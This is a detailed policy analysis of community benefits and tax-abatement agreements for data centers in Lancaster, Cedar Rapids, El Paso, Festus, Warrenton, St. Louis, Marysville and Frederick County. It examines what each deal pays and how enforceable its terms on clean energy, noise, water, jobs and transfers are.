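By the time the two sides negotiated, the city had already given up much of its power to block the data centers. In February 2025 its zoning officer advised the developers in writing that data centers counted as "wholesale trade and storage," a use the zoning code already allowed at both sites. The developers then bought the land and began work. The first building did not need the planning commission's approval because it would fit inside the footprint of the old plant (Reber, 2025, *Lancaster city data centers face zoning hearing, possible new regulations*). The second building did need approval, but the commission has to approve any plan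 that complies with the city's land development rules.

The council could still change the zoning code, and in August 2025 it voted unanimously to draft rules for data centers. Brigitte Meyer, a lawyer at the environmental group PennFuture, told Reber that new rules would apply to any project without a zoning permit or land development application when the council adopted them. Neither site had a permit or an application at that point. By October the developers had applied for the second Greenfield Road building, and a city official said there was "no definitive legal position" on whether the new rules would cover the project, according to Reber's *Data center's second phase expected to cost up to $2.5 billion* (2025).

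By Meyer's test, the city had the most bargaining power at Harrisburg Pike, where the developers had no timeline and had not applied, but even there its power was limited. Pennsylvania towns must allow every lawful kind of business somewhere (Spotlight PA, 2026), so Lancaster could not ban data centers outright. It could have directed them to other land or required a public hearing for each one, but the developers would probably have argued in court that they had relied on the zoning officer's opinion when they bought the site.

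### How the two sides reached the agreement

Frank Arcoleo, a Lancaster resident, appealed the zoning officer's decision, arguing that data centers and warehouses "are not the same thing." The developers sued to challenge the appeal's validity, and the appeal went on hold while a judge considered the lawsuit. The planning commission had scheduled a hearing on how the zoning officer reached the decision. It canceled the hearing after Mayor Danene Sorace and the officer declined to attend and answer questions, according to Reber's *Planners cancel data center hearing* (2025). The city's planning director argued that the commission had no jurisdiction over how officials interpret the zoning code.

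Meanwhile, the city was negotiating with Chirisa. On October 28 the council president said the city was still waiting for the agreement, according to The College Reporter, a student newspaper. The community group Lancaster Stands Up said it received a version of the text only two days before the vote, according to Columbia Law School. Four business and community organizations supported the deal in a joint letter that the Lancaster Chamber (2025) published. One of them, the county's economic development company, would get a seat on the committee that decides how to spend half of the money. The council approved the agreement on November 20 over the objections of residents who wanted it delayed or rejected (LancasterOnline, *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement*, 2025).

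In the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), both sides declare, for legal reasons, that the deal is not connected to any past or future permit. According to Spotlight PA (2026), anti-bribery laws make it hard for officials to openly accept benefits in exchange for approving a project, but officials can bind a developer to benefits that relate to the project's likely harms. The contract accordingly presents the developers' duties as responses to the city's concerns about the project.

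The developers did get one valuable written commitment from the city, which agreed that the zoning rules it was drafting would not affect either campus as long as the developers submit plans for Harrisburg Pike within two years.

### The $20 million and the bank behind it

The copy of the contract on the city's website has blanks for the exact date and the signatures, so details could have changed before signing. The table summarizes the contract's main duties.

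| Duty | Can anyone measure it? | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 million into two funds | yes | the recipients | the city draws on a letter of credit |
| Use only clean electricity | yes, mainly once, before opening | the owner or tenant certifies it | $2.5 million to $10 million per building |
| Use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day per campus | yes | nobody named | a possible court order |
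| Be no louder than the surroundings were before construction | yes, against a measured baseline | the owner | a possible court order |
| Repay emergency response costs above $25,000 | yes | the city sends an invoice | the unpaid bill |
| Hire local residents | no, only "good faith efforts" | nobody named | a possible court order |
| Remove computers from a closed building | partly, as the deadline is "promptly" | nobody named | a possible court order |
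| Report on clean energy every April | yes | the city council | a possible court order |

The payments are the agreement's best-protected promise. Half the money goes to the Lancaster County Community Foundation for economic development and half to a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. The developers owe $10 million for each of the two Greenfield Road buildings, with $5 million due by the first draw on the building's construction loan and $5 million within 30 days of its opening. If they never build the second one, the city and the foundation receive a total of only $10 million. The Harrisburg Pike building would be the largest of the three, at about a million square feet, but it requires no payment to either fund.

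The owners must also deliver a $20 million letter of credit by the time the first building's construction loan starts paying out. The city may choose to accept a guaranty from a company worth at least $100 million. New York had no such security when Greenland fell behind at Atlantic Yards.

A committee of six will decide by majority how to use the foundation's half. The developers have two seats and need only one other member's support to block a grant. The other four seats go to the city's planning director, the economic development company, the foundation and a mayoral appointee. Columbia Law School criticizes the lack of a direct community representative, though the mayor could appoint a resident. The city controls the other fund but has to consult the developers and let them audit it.

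### Clean electricity, proved once

The contract requires all of the campuses' electricity to come from clean sources, which include nuclear power. A developer can comply by contracting for such power or buying renewable energy credits from anywhere in the United States. These credits certify that someone generated renewable power, but not that the data center used it. Columbia Law School suggests that other towns rule out credits and require in-state clean power.

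The timing of the test matters more than the definition, because an owner can meet its duty for the whole 20-year term before a building opens. To do so, it submits an affidavit, or a certificate from the tenant, showing a clean-energy contract of at least ten years. If the first building opens in the summer of 2027 with a ten-year contract, its owner could use power from any source for the last eight years of the agreement. The owners would still have to tell the council each April what share of the electricity was clean, but they would face no penalty for a low share.

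An owner whose ten-year clean energy contract covers only 80% of a building's electricity makes a single payment of $2.5 million for a Greenfield Road building or $5 million for Harrisburg Pike. At 60% the payment doubles. These sums are small for the amount of electricity involved. If a Greenfield Road building drew 100 megawatts around the clock, the uncovered 20% would come to about 1.75 million megawatt-hours over ten years, and the $2.5 million payment would work out to $1.43 per megawatt-hour. The price is the same at 60%. An owner would save money by paying the penalty whenever credits cost more than that.

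Below 60%, a stricter rule requires the owner to show a contract for entirely clean power for at least the first year, and then to prove compliance every year or risk a lawsuit.

A separate $10 million letter of credit secures the clean-energy payments, but it may be too small. It shrinks by $2.5 million each time a building opens with a full clean-energy contract, so $5 million remains if both Greenfield Road buildings do that. If the Harrisburg Pike building then reaches only 60%, its owner owes $10 million. The city's only remedy for a missed payment is to draw on the letter, so on a literal reading of the contract, it could not collect the other $5 million.

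### Noise and water

Noise was one of the residents' main worries, and the contract is the only local limit on it. Lancaster's noise ordinance does not cover industrial noise, and later changes to it would not apply to the first building, according to Reber's *Data center noise won’t be regulated by Lancaster city ordinances* (2025). A contractor on the project said that people in the nearest homes, about 1,000 feet away, would hear nothing new over the traffic on Route 30. Rick Neitzel, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, responded that the data center's noise would continue at night, when traffic dies down.

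The contract addresses that objection by setting separate limits for day and night. Each limit is the average sound level during the quietest hour of that period, which an engineer measures at nearby homes before construction. Columbia Law School criticizes the contract for not stating a decibel figure, but the measurements will produce one, and a limit based on the quietest hour is stricter than one based on a typical hour.

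The limit has two larger problems. It applies to the sound a campus itself produces, so a campus can be as loud as its surroundings were. That would raise the total noise by three decibels, a small but noticeable increase. The baseline could also be wrong, because demolition at Greenfield Road began in August 2025, three months before the agreement, and any measurement made since then might include construction noise. The developers had commissioned a sound study by that summer, but the city had not asked for a copy because the study was unfinished.

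The owners have to test for noise when they complete "the DC Buildings on each Campus." They could argue that no test is due at Greenfield Road until the second building is finished, which would leave the first one untested until then. After that, the city can require a new test only in response to a complaint it finds reasonable, and only once every two years. A neighbor who complained a month after the last test might wait 23 months for another. The city could pay its own consultant to measure the noise from outside the fence.

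The city's page *About the Community Benefits Agreement* compares the water limit with the 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day that the previous user consumed. The developers conceded little by accepting it, because they had already told the Susquehanna River Basin Commission that each site would need no more than 20,000 gallons. Their design recirculates cooling water in a closed loop. The limit is useful mainly against a future owner who wants to switch to a system that uses more water. It covers only municipal water, and no one has to report usage, although the city could presumably check its own water meters.

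### Plans to be written later

Much of the detail depends on plans the developers had not yet written when the council voted. For Greenfield Road, they had 60 days to submit plans on noise, waste heat, emergencies, electronic waste and local hiring. The same plans for Harrisburg Pike are due 60 days after the owner signs a lease with a creditworthy tenant. The city must approve the noise and heat plans, but it cannot unreasonably withhold approval.

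This matters most for jobs. The owners "expect" about 150 workers at each campus, but that forecast is in the contract's background section and isn't binding. The hiring plan will contain percentage goals for local residents, but the contract sets no minimum for those goals and requires only good-faith efforts to reach them. By contrast, Michigan's 2024 exemption requires 30 jobs per data center.

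The decommissioning clause is also weak. When a building closes, the owner must remove the tenant's equipment and follow the law, but no bond or letter of credit covers the cost. The agreement expires in 2045. If data center operations stop before then, the two sides must negotiate its early termination, so the clause might end just when the city needs it.

### Going to court

An owner that misses a payment has ten business days after notice to make it. It has 30 days to cure any other breach, or 60 if it has started a repair that takes longer. If the owner misses these deadlines, the city can sue. Both sides agreed that money would be an inadequate remedy and that a court may order specific performance, a remedy that Pima County gave up the right to seek. The city describes an order to stop operations as "the strongest remedy available."

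A judge still has discretion, and might well hesitate to close a $6 billion data center over a small noise violation. The judge would more likely order the owner to install quieter fans, which the neighbors would probably prefer to a payment. But the contract has no liquidated damages for noise or water, so an owner loses nothing by staying in breach while the case goes on. The city would also have to pay its own lawyers, because no clause awards it legal fees. An owner's liability cannot exceed its interest in the property. A working data center is worth a great deal, but a lender with a mortgage on it would normally be paid before the city.

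Only the city and the owners can enforce the agreement. Residents cannot sue, and the contract creates no residents' board or independent monitor. Residents can submit complaints through a website the owners run, under procedures the owners write in consultation with the city. Enforcement against the owners therefore depends on how much effort future city governments put into checking compliance.

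The start date is another weak point. An owner owes almost nothing on a property until it has every final approval needed to operate there, with no appeal pending, and has closed a construction loan and started building. The one clear exception is $250,000 for planning how to spend the economic development money, which was due within 30 days of signing and counts toward the $20 million. The start-date clause overrides the rest of the contract, including the payment dates, so Arcoleo's zoning appeal might delay the benefits as well as the project. Read literally, the clause would also let an owner that built with its own cash escape its duties, because it would never take out a construction loan. A court would probably reject this reading, since other clauses set payment dates for owners that build without a loan, but the city would have to litigate to find out.

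### Whether CoreWeave is bound

Three Delaware project companies signed the agreement with the city, one for each building. Chirisa and Machine Investment Group are not parties, and neither is CoreWeave, which is named only as the first building's initial tenant. An AI company that rents computers from CoreWeave is even further removed from the agreement, since it is only a customer of the tenant. None of the terms restrict what tenants do with the computers or concern AI models.

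The agreement could still affect CoreWeave. A court order to reduce noise or stop work at the building would disrupt its business, and the owner may have passed some duties on to it through the lease. As the tenant, CoreWeave can also supply the certificate that settles the clean-energy question for 20 years, but the city would have no contract with CoreWeave to rely on if that certificate were wrong.

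The agreement still applies if the buildings are sold. An owner must get any buyer to take on its obligations before the sale, and the contract binds successors even if the owner fails to do so. This avoids the problem in Brooklyn, where it was unclear who had inherited Forest City's promises. Lancaster cannot veto a buyer, however.

### The city's case and the residents' case

Lancaster officials present the agreement as a legally enforceable way to protect neighborhoods near the sites. The city says it gave the developers no tax breaks, so the $20 million, unlike Marysville's yearly payment, does not return part of a tax the city gave up. Sorace argued that these would be the only data centers in Lancaster because the city has no space for more, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement*.

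Residents objected to the terms and to how late they saw them. In December 2025 Arcoleo told The Keystone (2025) that the agreement was essentially an attempt to limit the harm the data centers could do. Arcoleo was also concerned about electricity bills, which the contract does not address, and was working with the legal group Earthjustice on a proposal to state regulators. The proposal would require utilities to sign standard contracts with very large customers, so that households do not pay for the grid upgrades those customers need. The developers say they are spending $200 million on grid upgrades themselves.

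The city's case for the agreement is strong for the first Greenfield Road building. The city had little legal power to stop the building, and without the agreement it would have had no local noise limit and no $10 million. The case is less clear for the second building, because nobody had settled whether the new zoning rules would apply to it.

Harrisburg Pike looks like the weakest part of the bargain. According to Govly's *City Council Meeting* (2026), the council passed its zoning amendment in July 2026. The amendment allows new data centers on only 16 parcels, and each one needs a public hearing and a special exception and must meet standards for noise and air quality. Both of Chirisa's campuses are exempt, so the city gave up its best chance to put the largest building through a public hearing. That building also pays nothing into the funds. In return, the city got the clean-energy terms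 and the limits on noise and water. It also avoided a possible lawsuit, which it might have lost, over the zoning officer's opinion.

At that July meeting, many residents asked for a moratorium or stricter rules. Council members acknowledged that state law limited what they could do.

### Construction through 2026

The first building is under construction inside the old printing plant, and CoreWeave is its only tenant. The developers aim to finish it in the summer of 2027, according to Baxtel's *CoreWeave*, an entry in an industry directory. The second building received conditional preliminary approval on July 1, 2026, but a final plan is still to come, according to Govly's *Planning Commission Meeting* (2026). Residents again objected to the city treating data centers as warehouses, and the commission replied that its job was to check the plan against the ordinance. Under the contract, work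 on the second building was expected to start in August 2026 and work on the Harrisburg Pike building in November. In the spring, GatherGov, which tracks local government meetings, still listed Harrisburg Pike as in pre-development.

The $250,000 planning payment fell due around the end of 2025. Another $4.75 million should follow by the first draw on the first building's construction loan, unless the pending appeal gives the owner grounds to wait. The city's page on the agreement lists this schedule but no payments received. Nobody can test the operating limits on noise, water and electricity until the first building opens in 2027.

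## Tax abatements exchanged for payments: Cedar Rapids, El Paso, Festus and Warrenton

Lancaster gave its developers no tax break, but many other host communities have given one. Six of the ten agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared in September 2026 give the developer some tax relief, and in four of those six the developer also pays local governments or a community fund. The value of such a deal to the community depends mostly on how far the tax it gives up exceeds what it gets back, and on whether the developer would have built there anyway.

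These contracts are hard to find, so the Federation of American Scientists followed leads in blog posts and local news, and filed public records requests for contracts that were not online. Someone had already written about the ten deals it found, so they may not be typical. Two of the documents are not signed contracts. The Federation used the terms of an agreement the city still had to finish for St. Louis, and a cost-benefit analysis for Warrenton, Missouri.

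All ten documents have terms on compliance with the law, and nine cover remedies. Eight list payments, and eight cover roads, pipes or other public works. Fewer address what neighbors complain about. Six mention water, five noise and two electronic waste, and some of those terms add little. In Festus, Missouri, the 60-decibel noise limit at the edge of residential property was already in the city code. Clean energy is optional in DeKalb, and in Pima County the developer decides how much of its projected contributions to pay.

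| City | Developer | AI or cloud company behind it | Tax relief | Developer's payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | QTS | not named | 70% rebate for 20 years per phase | up to $18 million |
| El Paso, Texas | Wurldwide LLC | Meta | 80% for up to 25 years per phase | no community fund |
| Festus, Missouri | CRG | not named | 100% of equipment tax, falling to 75%, over 25 years | $45 million |
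| Warrenton, Missouri | Crusoe | not named | 75% of most equipment tax for 15 to 20 years | about $79 million |

### When the Cedar Rapids rebate pays off

In January 2025 Cedar Rapids approved a development agreement with QTS for a data center campus costing at least $750 million. The city will rebate 70% of the tax on the property's added value for 20 years and 75% of the franchise fees it collects through the electric utility. QTS will pay $300,000 a year for each phase of the campus into a "community betterment fund," up to $18 million in total. The city expected the project to generate $1 billion in property tax and QTS to get $529 million of it back (Baranowski, 2025, *Cedar Rapids City Council approves data center agreement*).

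*kept with the rebate = $1,000 million − $529 million + $18 million = $489 million*

Without a rebate, the city would have collected the full $1 billion if QTS had still come, and nothing if it had gone elsewhere. If *p* is the chance that QTS would have come anyway, refusing the rebate was worth *p* × $1,000 million on average. The deal beats that only if *p* is below about 49%. (The $1 billion is an estimate of all property tax, so the county and schools may get some of the $489 million.)

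Mayor Tiffany O'Donnell evidently thought there was almost no chance the company would come without the rebate. "If Cedar Rapids doesn't compete, we lose," she told the council. But the University of Georgia estimated that 70% of data center projects in Georgia would probably have come without state incentives. If the same chance applied in Cedar Rapids, refusing the rebate would have been worth $700 million on average. However, a company can avoid one city's taxes more easily than a whole state's, since it may find similar power and land in the next county. Cedar Rapids also gave Google a 70% exemption for 20 years on a separate campus in the same industrial park, according to The Gazette. Both companies got the same percentage, which suggests the city offered a going rate rather than estimating what each one needed.

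The 49% figure also leaves out the cost of serving the campus and later tax revenue. If serving the campus cost the public $100 million, the deal would be worth making only if *p* were below 43%. O'Donnell expected the site to yield at least $100 million a year after the rebates end, and counting ten years of that revenue would raise the threshold to 74%. That revenue is distant and uncertain, though, because the buildings will be at least 20 years old by then. Discounting would shrink it considerably but would barely change the 49%, since the city collects the tax and pays the rebate in the same years.

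Critics of benefit funds tend to compare the fund with the rebate alone. Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits from a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order* argues that data centers should first pay their taxes. The Federation's test, that payments should at least match the tax saved, would have required a fund of $529 million instead of $18 million. That test assumes the developer would have come without the rebate. O'Donnell assumes it would not have, in which case the city would have made money even without a fund. The Federation and O'Donnell disagree about *p*, and the city did not publish an estimate of it.

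In December 2025 the council approved an amended agreement for up to seven phases and an expected $1.75 billion of investment. Corridor Business Journal's *Scope of QTS data project in Cedar Rapids continuing to grow* reports that the project is now expected to generate $2 billion in property tax and that QTS could get back up to $1 billion of it. The fund's limit stayed at $18 million. Each phase contributes at most $6 million, so three phases paying the maximum would reach the limit and the other four would add nothing. In January QTS was due to pay the fund 3.4 cents per dollar of rebate, and by December that had fallen to 1.8 cents.

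The break-even chance barely changed, at 51%, because the rebate grew as the tax did. The city had reopened the contract, mainly so that QTS could add a separate company to own each building, but it did not get a larger share. The Federation recommends that governments grant tax relief only if they can renegotiate after five years, because nobody knows how the value of these properties will change. A developer that has to borrow for 20 years would object. An uncapped fund that grows with each phase would have achieved some of the same result without renegotiation.

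### El Paso's contracts with Meta

El Paso gave more tax relief but got no community fund. In December 2023, the city approved contracts with Wurldwide LLC for a data center on about 1,039 acres of city land. The city's page *Data Centers* identifies the data center as a project of Meta, which develops AI models.

A tax abatement agreement cancels 80% of the city's property tax on each phase for ten years, the longest period Texas allows. Under the City of El Paso's *380 Economic Development Program Agreement*, the city then pays grants equal to 80% of the tax for another 15 years. Each phase could therefore get 25 years of relief if it fits within the contracts' 35-year term. The Federation reports 15 years of relief for the first phase, but under the contract the grants begin only after the abatement ends. The Federation puts the total relief from the city and county at up to $550 million,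 while Good Jobs First puts it at $688 million.

In return, the company must invest at least $800 million and eventually have 50 full-time jobs across all phases. It must also rebuild a road, for which the city will repay up to $7.5 million or slightly more. Meta's plans now far exceed the investment and job requirements. In March 2026 it said it would spend more than $10 billion and expected more than 300 jobs at the site, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). Meta could therefore employ 250 fewer people than it forecasts without penalty. The tax relief, however, is a percentage with no dollar cap, so it grows with the investment.

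The company can end either contract at any time and for any reason by giving notice, but the city can do so only for cause. In April 2026 the City of El Paso (2026) said that ending the contracts without cause could make it liable for more than $1 billion. It also expects more than $400 million in tax from the project over 25 years. Mayor Renard Johnson pointed out that most current council members had not voted on the deal.

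El Paso is writing a data center policy, but the contract largely shields this project from it. The city agreed not to adopt rules that hurt the project or the data center industry. Measures that limit the project's timing or raise its fees apply only if they are citywide and necessary for public health and safety. The contract also bars city staff from recommending a new tax aimed at data centers during the 35-year term.

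### Festus and Warrenton: relief on the servers

Missouri taxes equipment as personal property, and in a data center the equipment is often worth more than the building. Festus and Warrenton both reduced the tax on equipment and left the tax on land and buildings unchanged.

The Festus council approved a $6 billion data center plan in March 2026. CRG, the data center development arm of the construction company Clayco, would develop the site for an operator not yet identified, according to the Jefferson County Leader. CRG would pay no tax on equipment for five years, 5% of the normal amount for the next ten, and 25% for the ten after that. If the equipment's taxable value stayed the same, the public would collect 12% of the normal tax over the 25 years.

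CRG also agreed to pay the city $40 million over ten years and $5 million toward a fire station. The city gets all of this money but gives up only part of the tax. It projects that it would receive $89 million, or about 11%, of the $800 million that all local taxing districts would collect from the project in property tax and payments in lieu of taxes, according to the Jefferson County Leader. If the city bears a similar share of the tax relief, the other districts bear most of the lost revenue and have no claim on the $45 million. Schools usually have the most to lose. In St. Louis, for example, they would receive the largest share of the projected tax from the data center.

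A city official told the Festus council that "this agreement is not required for a data center to move forward." He seems to have meant that CRG could legally build without it, though CRG might not have chosen to. However, Jefferson Review's *CRG Makes Economic Case for Festus Data Center in Packed Press Conference* reports that Clayco's Bob Clark had earlier said the project would go ahead without tax abatement. Clark may have meant only the tax on land and buildings, which CRG agreed to pay in full. If he meant every tax, the relief on equipment did not attract the project.

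Festus got commitments that a tax bill would not have provided. CRG would offer to buy 12 nearby homes from owners who want to leave and pay for all the roads and pipes the project needs. St. Louis Public Radio's *Festus council approves $6 billion data center plan despite massive public pushback* (2026) quotes the city's warning that without an agreement it would lose "a significant measure of control over the site configuration." The payments depend on CRG receiving the equipment abatement, so Festus cannot withdraw the tax relief and keep the money.

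Warrenton's aldermen voted four to two to approve a deal with Crusoe, which is also building the data centers in Abilene. The city, which had 8,429 residents in 2020, will issue $85 billion in bonds, mainly as a legal device for the tax abatement. Under a Missouri law known as Chapter 100, the city takes title to the equipment and leases it back to the developer, who owes no personal property tax on it while the bonds are outstanding.

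Residents should not have to repay such bonds. In Liberty, Missouri, the developer buys the bonds itself and the city does not back them, according to KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026). Montgomery County plans to issue up to $100 billion in bonds under the same law for a Google data center, according to KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026). The size of these bonds shows how much equipment the companies might install over the life of a project, and therefore how much tax is at stake.

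In Warrenton, Crusoe would pay most local taxing bodies 25% of the normal equipment tax, though the fire and ambulance districts can claim the full amount. It would also pay $45 million to the county sheriff and $30 million to an emergency services board, each over 15 years, and $4 million to the city. The school district would get $100,000 on top of its share of the reduced tax. The payment to the emergency services board depends on the state approving a second tax break, a sales-tax exemption for the project.

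Liberty is one of the few places where a developer's payments are easy to compare with its tax savings. Metrobloks would contribute $28 million there and save $202.7 million in tax, or about 14 cents contributed for each dollar saved. That is four times the rate in the first Cedar Rapids agreement, though a city would have done better by offering no tax relief if Metrobloks had come anyway.

### What a missed target costs the developer

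The agreements attach very different prices to failure.

| City | What goes wrong | What the city can do |
|---|---|---|
| El Paso | fewer than 50 jobs | cut the 80% tax relief by 8 percentage points per missing job, and to zero at 40 jobs or fewer |
| Warrenton | fewer than 35 jobs in a phase | collect extra payments in lieu of tax |
| St. Louis | fewer than 25 jobs in year one, 50 in year two or 100 later | collect $2,000 per missing job |
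| St. Louis | tax revenue below projections from 2029 | collect $15,000 per $100,000 missing |
| Marysville | data center closed for more than a year | recover up to 100% of the tax for that year and the two before |
| Cedar Rapids | a default that lasts beyond 60 days | suspend or end the agreement, or sue and recover legal fees |
| Festus | a default that lasts beyond 30 days | meet, then mediate, then sue |

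El Paso's reduction per missing job is by far the largest. If the normal city tax on a phase were $10 million a year, each missing job would cost the company $800,000, and a shortfall of ten jobs, leaving 40, would cost it the whole $8 million of relief. The same shortfall in St. Louis would cost $20,000. El Paso also does not have to claw anything back from Meta, because it can bill more tax or pay a smaller grant.

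The penalty takes effect late, however. The company has seven years from the start of its foundations to finish the first phase, and another four to reach 50 jobs. If it began the foundations in 2026 and finished the phase in 2028, the abatement could start in 2029, but the jobs condition would not apply until 2037, after eight of the abatement's ten years. The company then has 180 days to fix a shortfall, and the city's only remedy is to reduce that year's tax relief.

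El Paso's contracts contain almost no clawback. The company keeps past grants even if it defaults, unless a court convicts it of knowingly employing undocumented workers. The city's abatement contract with Wurldwide requires repayment if the company misses the $800 million investment target or the completion deadline. But the abatement starts only after the company meets that target, so there would probably be little to repay.

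Warrenton requires more of its developer than El Paso does. Crusoe must create 70 jobs over two phases, paying an average of at least $100,000 a year, while El Paso's 50 jobs need only pay the local median wage. Crusoe's five-year deadline for each phase also runs from when that phase actually opens, not from the latest date it could have opened. The Federation's summary does not give the size of the extra payments, so it is unclear whether paying them would be cheaper for Crusoe than hiring.

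St. Louis has no tax relief to take back because the developer agreed not to seek any. The city negotiated liquidated damages instead. If the data center employed nobody for 20 years, the developer would owe about $3.75 million, assuming the $2,000 penalty per missing job falls due each year. The penalty for a shortfall in tax revenue is larger. The city's summary, *Armory Innovation Data Center Project*, projects about $432 million in tax revenue over ten years, an average of $43 million a year. If revenue fell 10% short, the developer would owe about $650,000 a year, more than three times the annual penalty for having none of the 100 jobs.

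The same terms would bar the owner from leasing mainly to cryptocurrency miners or for "other undesirable business uses," and would require it to name its tenants publicly unless national security prevents that. None of the other nine agreements compared appears to restrict how tenants use their computers in this way.

Marysville's clawback applies if a data center closes. If one closed in its eighth year after saving $10 million a year, the developer would have saved $80 million and the city could recover at most $30 million. A lien secures this claim by giving the city a right to be paid from the property. Such liens seem to be established in Ohio, since New Albany's *Sample Data Center CRA Agreement* (2026) includes a standard form for giving notice of one. Several people the Federation interviewed did not know of any data center that had shut down, so it is unclear how much an empty one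 would sell for.

The Marysville contract appears to be with Marysville Land Company, a developer that presented a 590-acre site and a 15-year abatement to the school board in November 2025, according to Citizen Portal's *Developers pitch 590‑acre Marysville South site* (2025). The tenant is unknown. Amazon has a separate deal in the city that exempts its data centers from all property tax for 30 years, as Data Center Dynamics' *AWS gets go-ahead for data center campus in Marysville, Ohio* reports. The City of New Albany's *Marysville Data Center Presentation* (2026) lists Amazon's payments in return as $1,041,500 a year and $15.6 million in total, so they would cover only 15 of the 30 years.

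### Whether the job targets are binding

The Federation concludes that none of the ten agreements contains binding job requirements, "just projections, if at all." Yet its summaries describe penalties for creating too few jobs in El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis. The conflict is partly due to confusion about what "binding" means.

The conclusion is right about Marysville and Pima County, where the numbers are forecasts, and about Lancaster's 150 jobs. It is also literally right about El Paso, because the contract states that nothing in it requires the company to create 50 jobs, so the city cannot sue for them. The company must create the jobs to get the full tax relief, but it does not breach the contract if it instead employs ten people and pays its taxes.

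That claim is wrong, or at least too strong, for the other agreements. The St. Louis terms set minimum numbers and a payment for missing them. This would be an enforceable duty once the parties sign, although breaking it would cost the developer little. In Warrenton the developer "must" create the jobs or pay more. Baranowski reports that QTS must create at least 15 jobs per phase in Cedar Rapids, and the city has general remedies for default, including a lawsuit. *Cedar Rapids City Council OKs amended QTS development agreement* (Nieland, 2025) puts the total at 105 jobs if QTS builds all seven phases. If the rebates reached $1 billion, that would be about $9.5 million per job.

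A term that imposes no duty to hire can therefore be stronger than one that does. Meta has no duty to hire anyone in El Paso, but it could lose millions of dollars a year if its workforce there fell to 40. The developer in St. Louis would have a duty to provide 100 jobs, but could ignore it by paying $200,000 a year.

### New owners and lenders

A developer may want to transfer its contract so that it can move each building into a separate project company, sell the campus or let the tenant take over. In El Paso, Wurldwide can transfer its rights and duties to an affiliate, a future owner or a tenant by giving notice, without the city's consent. It is then free of the duties it transferred, and the company that takes them on could have no other assets.

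Free transfer matters less in El Paso, because the city's main remedy is to withhold tax relief, which it can do no matter who the owner is. It is more dangerous where the developer owes money. Festus is relying on ten years of payments, and its agreement lets CRG make certain "Permitted Transfers" without consent. If one of those transfers made a company with few assets responsible for the payments, the city could have trouble collecting. A guaranty from Clayco would reduce that risk.

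Cedar Rapids normally requires both its written consent to a transfer and the new owner's written promise to take on the duties. Consent isn't required for leases, assignments of the developer's assets or transfers of the project to affiliates, which together cover much of what a developer is likely to do. QTS has at least made each building's owner a party to the agreement, so the city will have a contract with the company that owns the property.

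Transfers can also help a city. According to the Warrenton analysis, Crusoe is expected either to assign its equipment lease to the company that will use the equipment or to sublease the equipment to it. An assignment would give the city a direct contract with the AI or cloud company, which Lancaster does not have with CoreWeave. Under a sublease, the city's contract would remain with Crusoe.

Marysville's developer can also transfer its contract freely, but the lien stays attached to the property, so the city could still claim against a closed data center after the original developer left. That claim might be worth little if a construction lender had first claim on the sale proceeds.

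Lenders want protection because a developer's default could end the tax relief that made the project worth financing. In El Paso, a lender can ask for a copy of any default notice and then has 120 days to fix the problem, though it has no duty to do so. The city cannot use its remedies during that time. If the contract ends because of a default or bankruptcy, the city must negotiate in good faith over a new one with the most senior lender that asks, but the city doesn't have to sign. DeKalb's agreement gives lenders much the same rights.

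Such clauses are reasonable up to a point, because a city is better off if a bank pays an overdue bill to save its loan than if the city has to fight a long lawsuit. But they also slow the city down, and a lender that takes over a campus could get the tax relief without being bound by the developer's promises. El Paso can end the contract after a foreclosure, subject to the lender's rights. Under Cedar Rapids' more precise rule, the city can declare a default if the new owner of a foreclosed building refuses to join the agreement, but only for that phase of the campus.

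## Frederick County, Maryland: a development agreement that also binds the county

El Paso promised not to adopt rules that would hurt Meta's data center. A draft agreement in Frederick County, Maryland, set out in more detail what would happen if the county broke a similar promise. The developer, Catellus, offered more than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects. In return, the county would have kept its current development rules for the site for eight to thirteen years.

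Catellus submitted the draft community benefits agreement on September 1, 2026. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater rejected it on September 14, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). Nobody signed it, although the Federation of American Scientists counts it among ten executed agreements.

### Why developers want the rules frozen

A local government can normally change its zoning after a developer has bought land and drawn up plans. The developer is protected from such a change only once its right to build under the old rules has "vested." In Maryland, this traditionally required visible construction under a valid building permit, as a developer's lawyer explained at a 2014 hearing quoted in *Lillian C. Blentlinger, LLC William L. Blentlinger, LLC v. Cleanwater Linganore, Inc* (Watts, 2017), a decision of the state's highest court. A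 campus that takes ten years to build is exposed to rezoning for much of that time. For example, a council elected in year four could rezone the land meant for buildings planned for year six.

An ordinary contract may not solve the problem, because courts have been reluctant to let one council bargain away the next council's zoning powers. In *Bollech v. Charles County, MD* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled against developers who tried to use a 1989 agreement to stop the county from enforcing a rezoning.

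A 1995 Maryland statute authorizes such contracts, called Development Rights and Responsibilities Agreements. The rules on the property's use, density and intensity stay as they were when the parties signed, but the local government can enforce a later rule if it determines the rule is essential to public health, safety or welfare.

Maryland's legislature was balancing developers' wish for certainty against local governments' wish for greater public benefits, according to an opinion published by Maryland Courts. But its statute on development agreements does not require a county to obtain greater benefits. In the case before the court, Frederick County had frozen the rules for up to 675 homes on the Blentlinger family's farmland. When opponents asked the developer's lawyer what the public gained, the lawyer replied that certainty was itself a public benefit, and also pointed to roads and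 a site for a middle school. The county's planning director then acknowledged that the county would have required the school site anyway. The court upheld the agreement, ruling that it did not need to provide any "enhanced public benefit."

A county can therefore grant a freeze and get almost nothing in return. It can also use one to ask for things it would not get through ordinary zoning, within the constitutional limits on what governments may demand.

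### What Catellus offered

The Frederick Digital Campus is on the site of the former Eastalco aluminum smelter near Adamstown. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026) lists $40 million for a community center and recreation, $30 million for renovating an elementary school, and $14.5 million for job training and technical education. Farmland preservation would have received $10.5 million, landscaping and trails $10 million, a community solar project $5 million, and the volunteer fire company $1 million for a new engine. The seven items total $111 million.

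The county could have moved money among these projects without Catellus's consent. This would have helped if the school had cost less than expected, but it also meant that Adamstown residents could not count on any one project.

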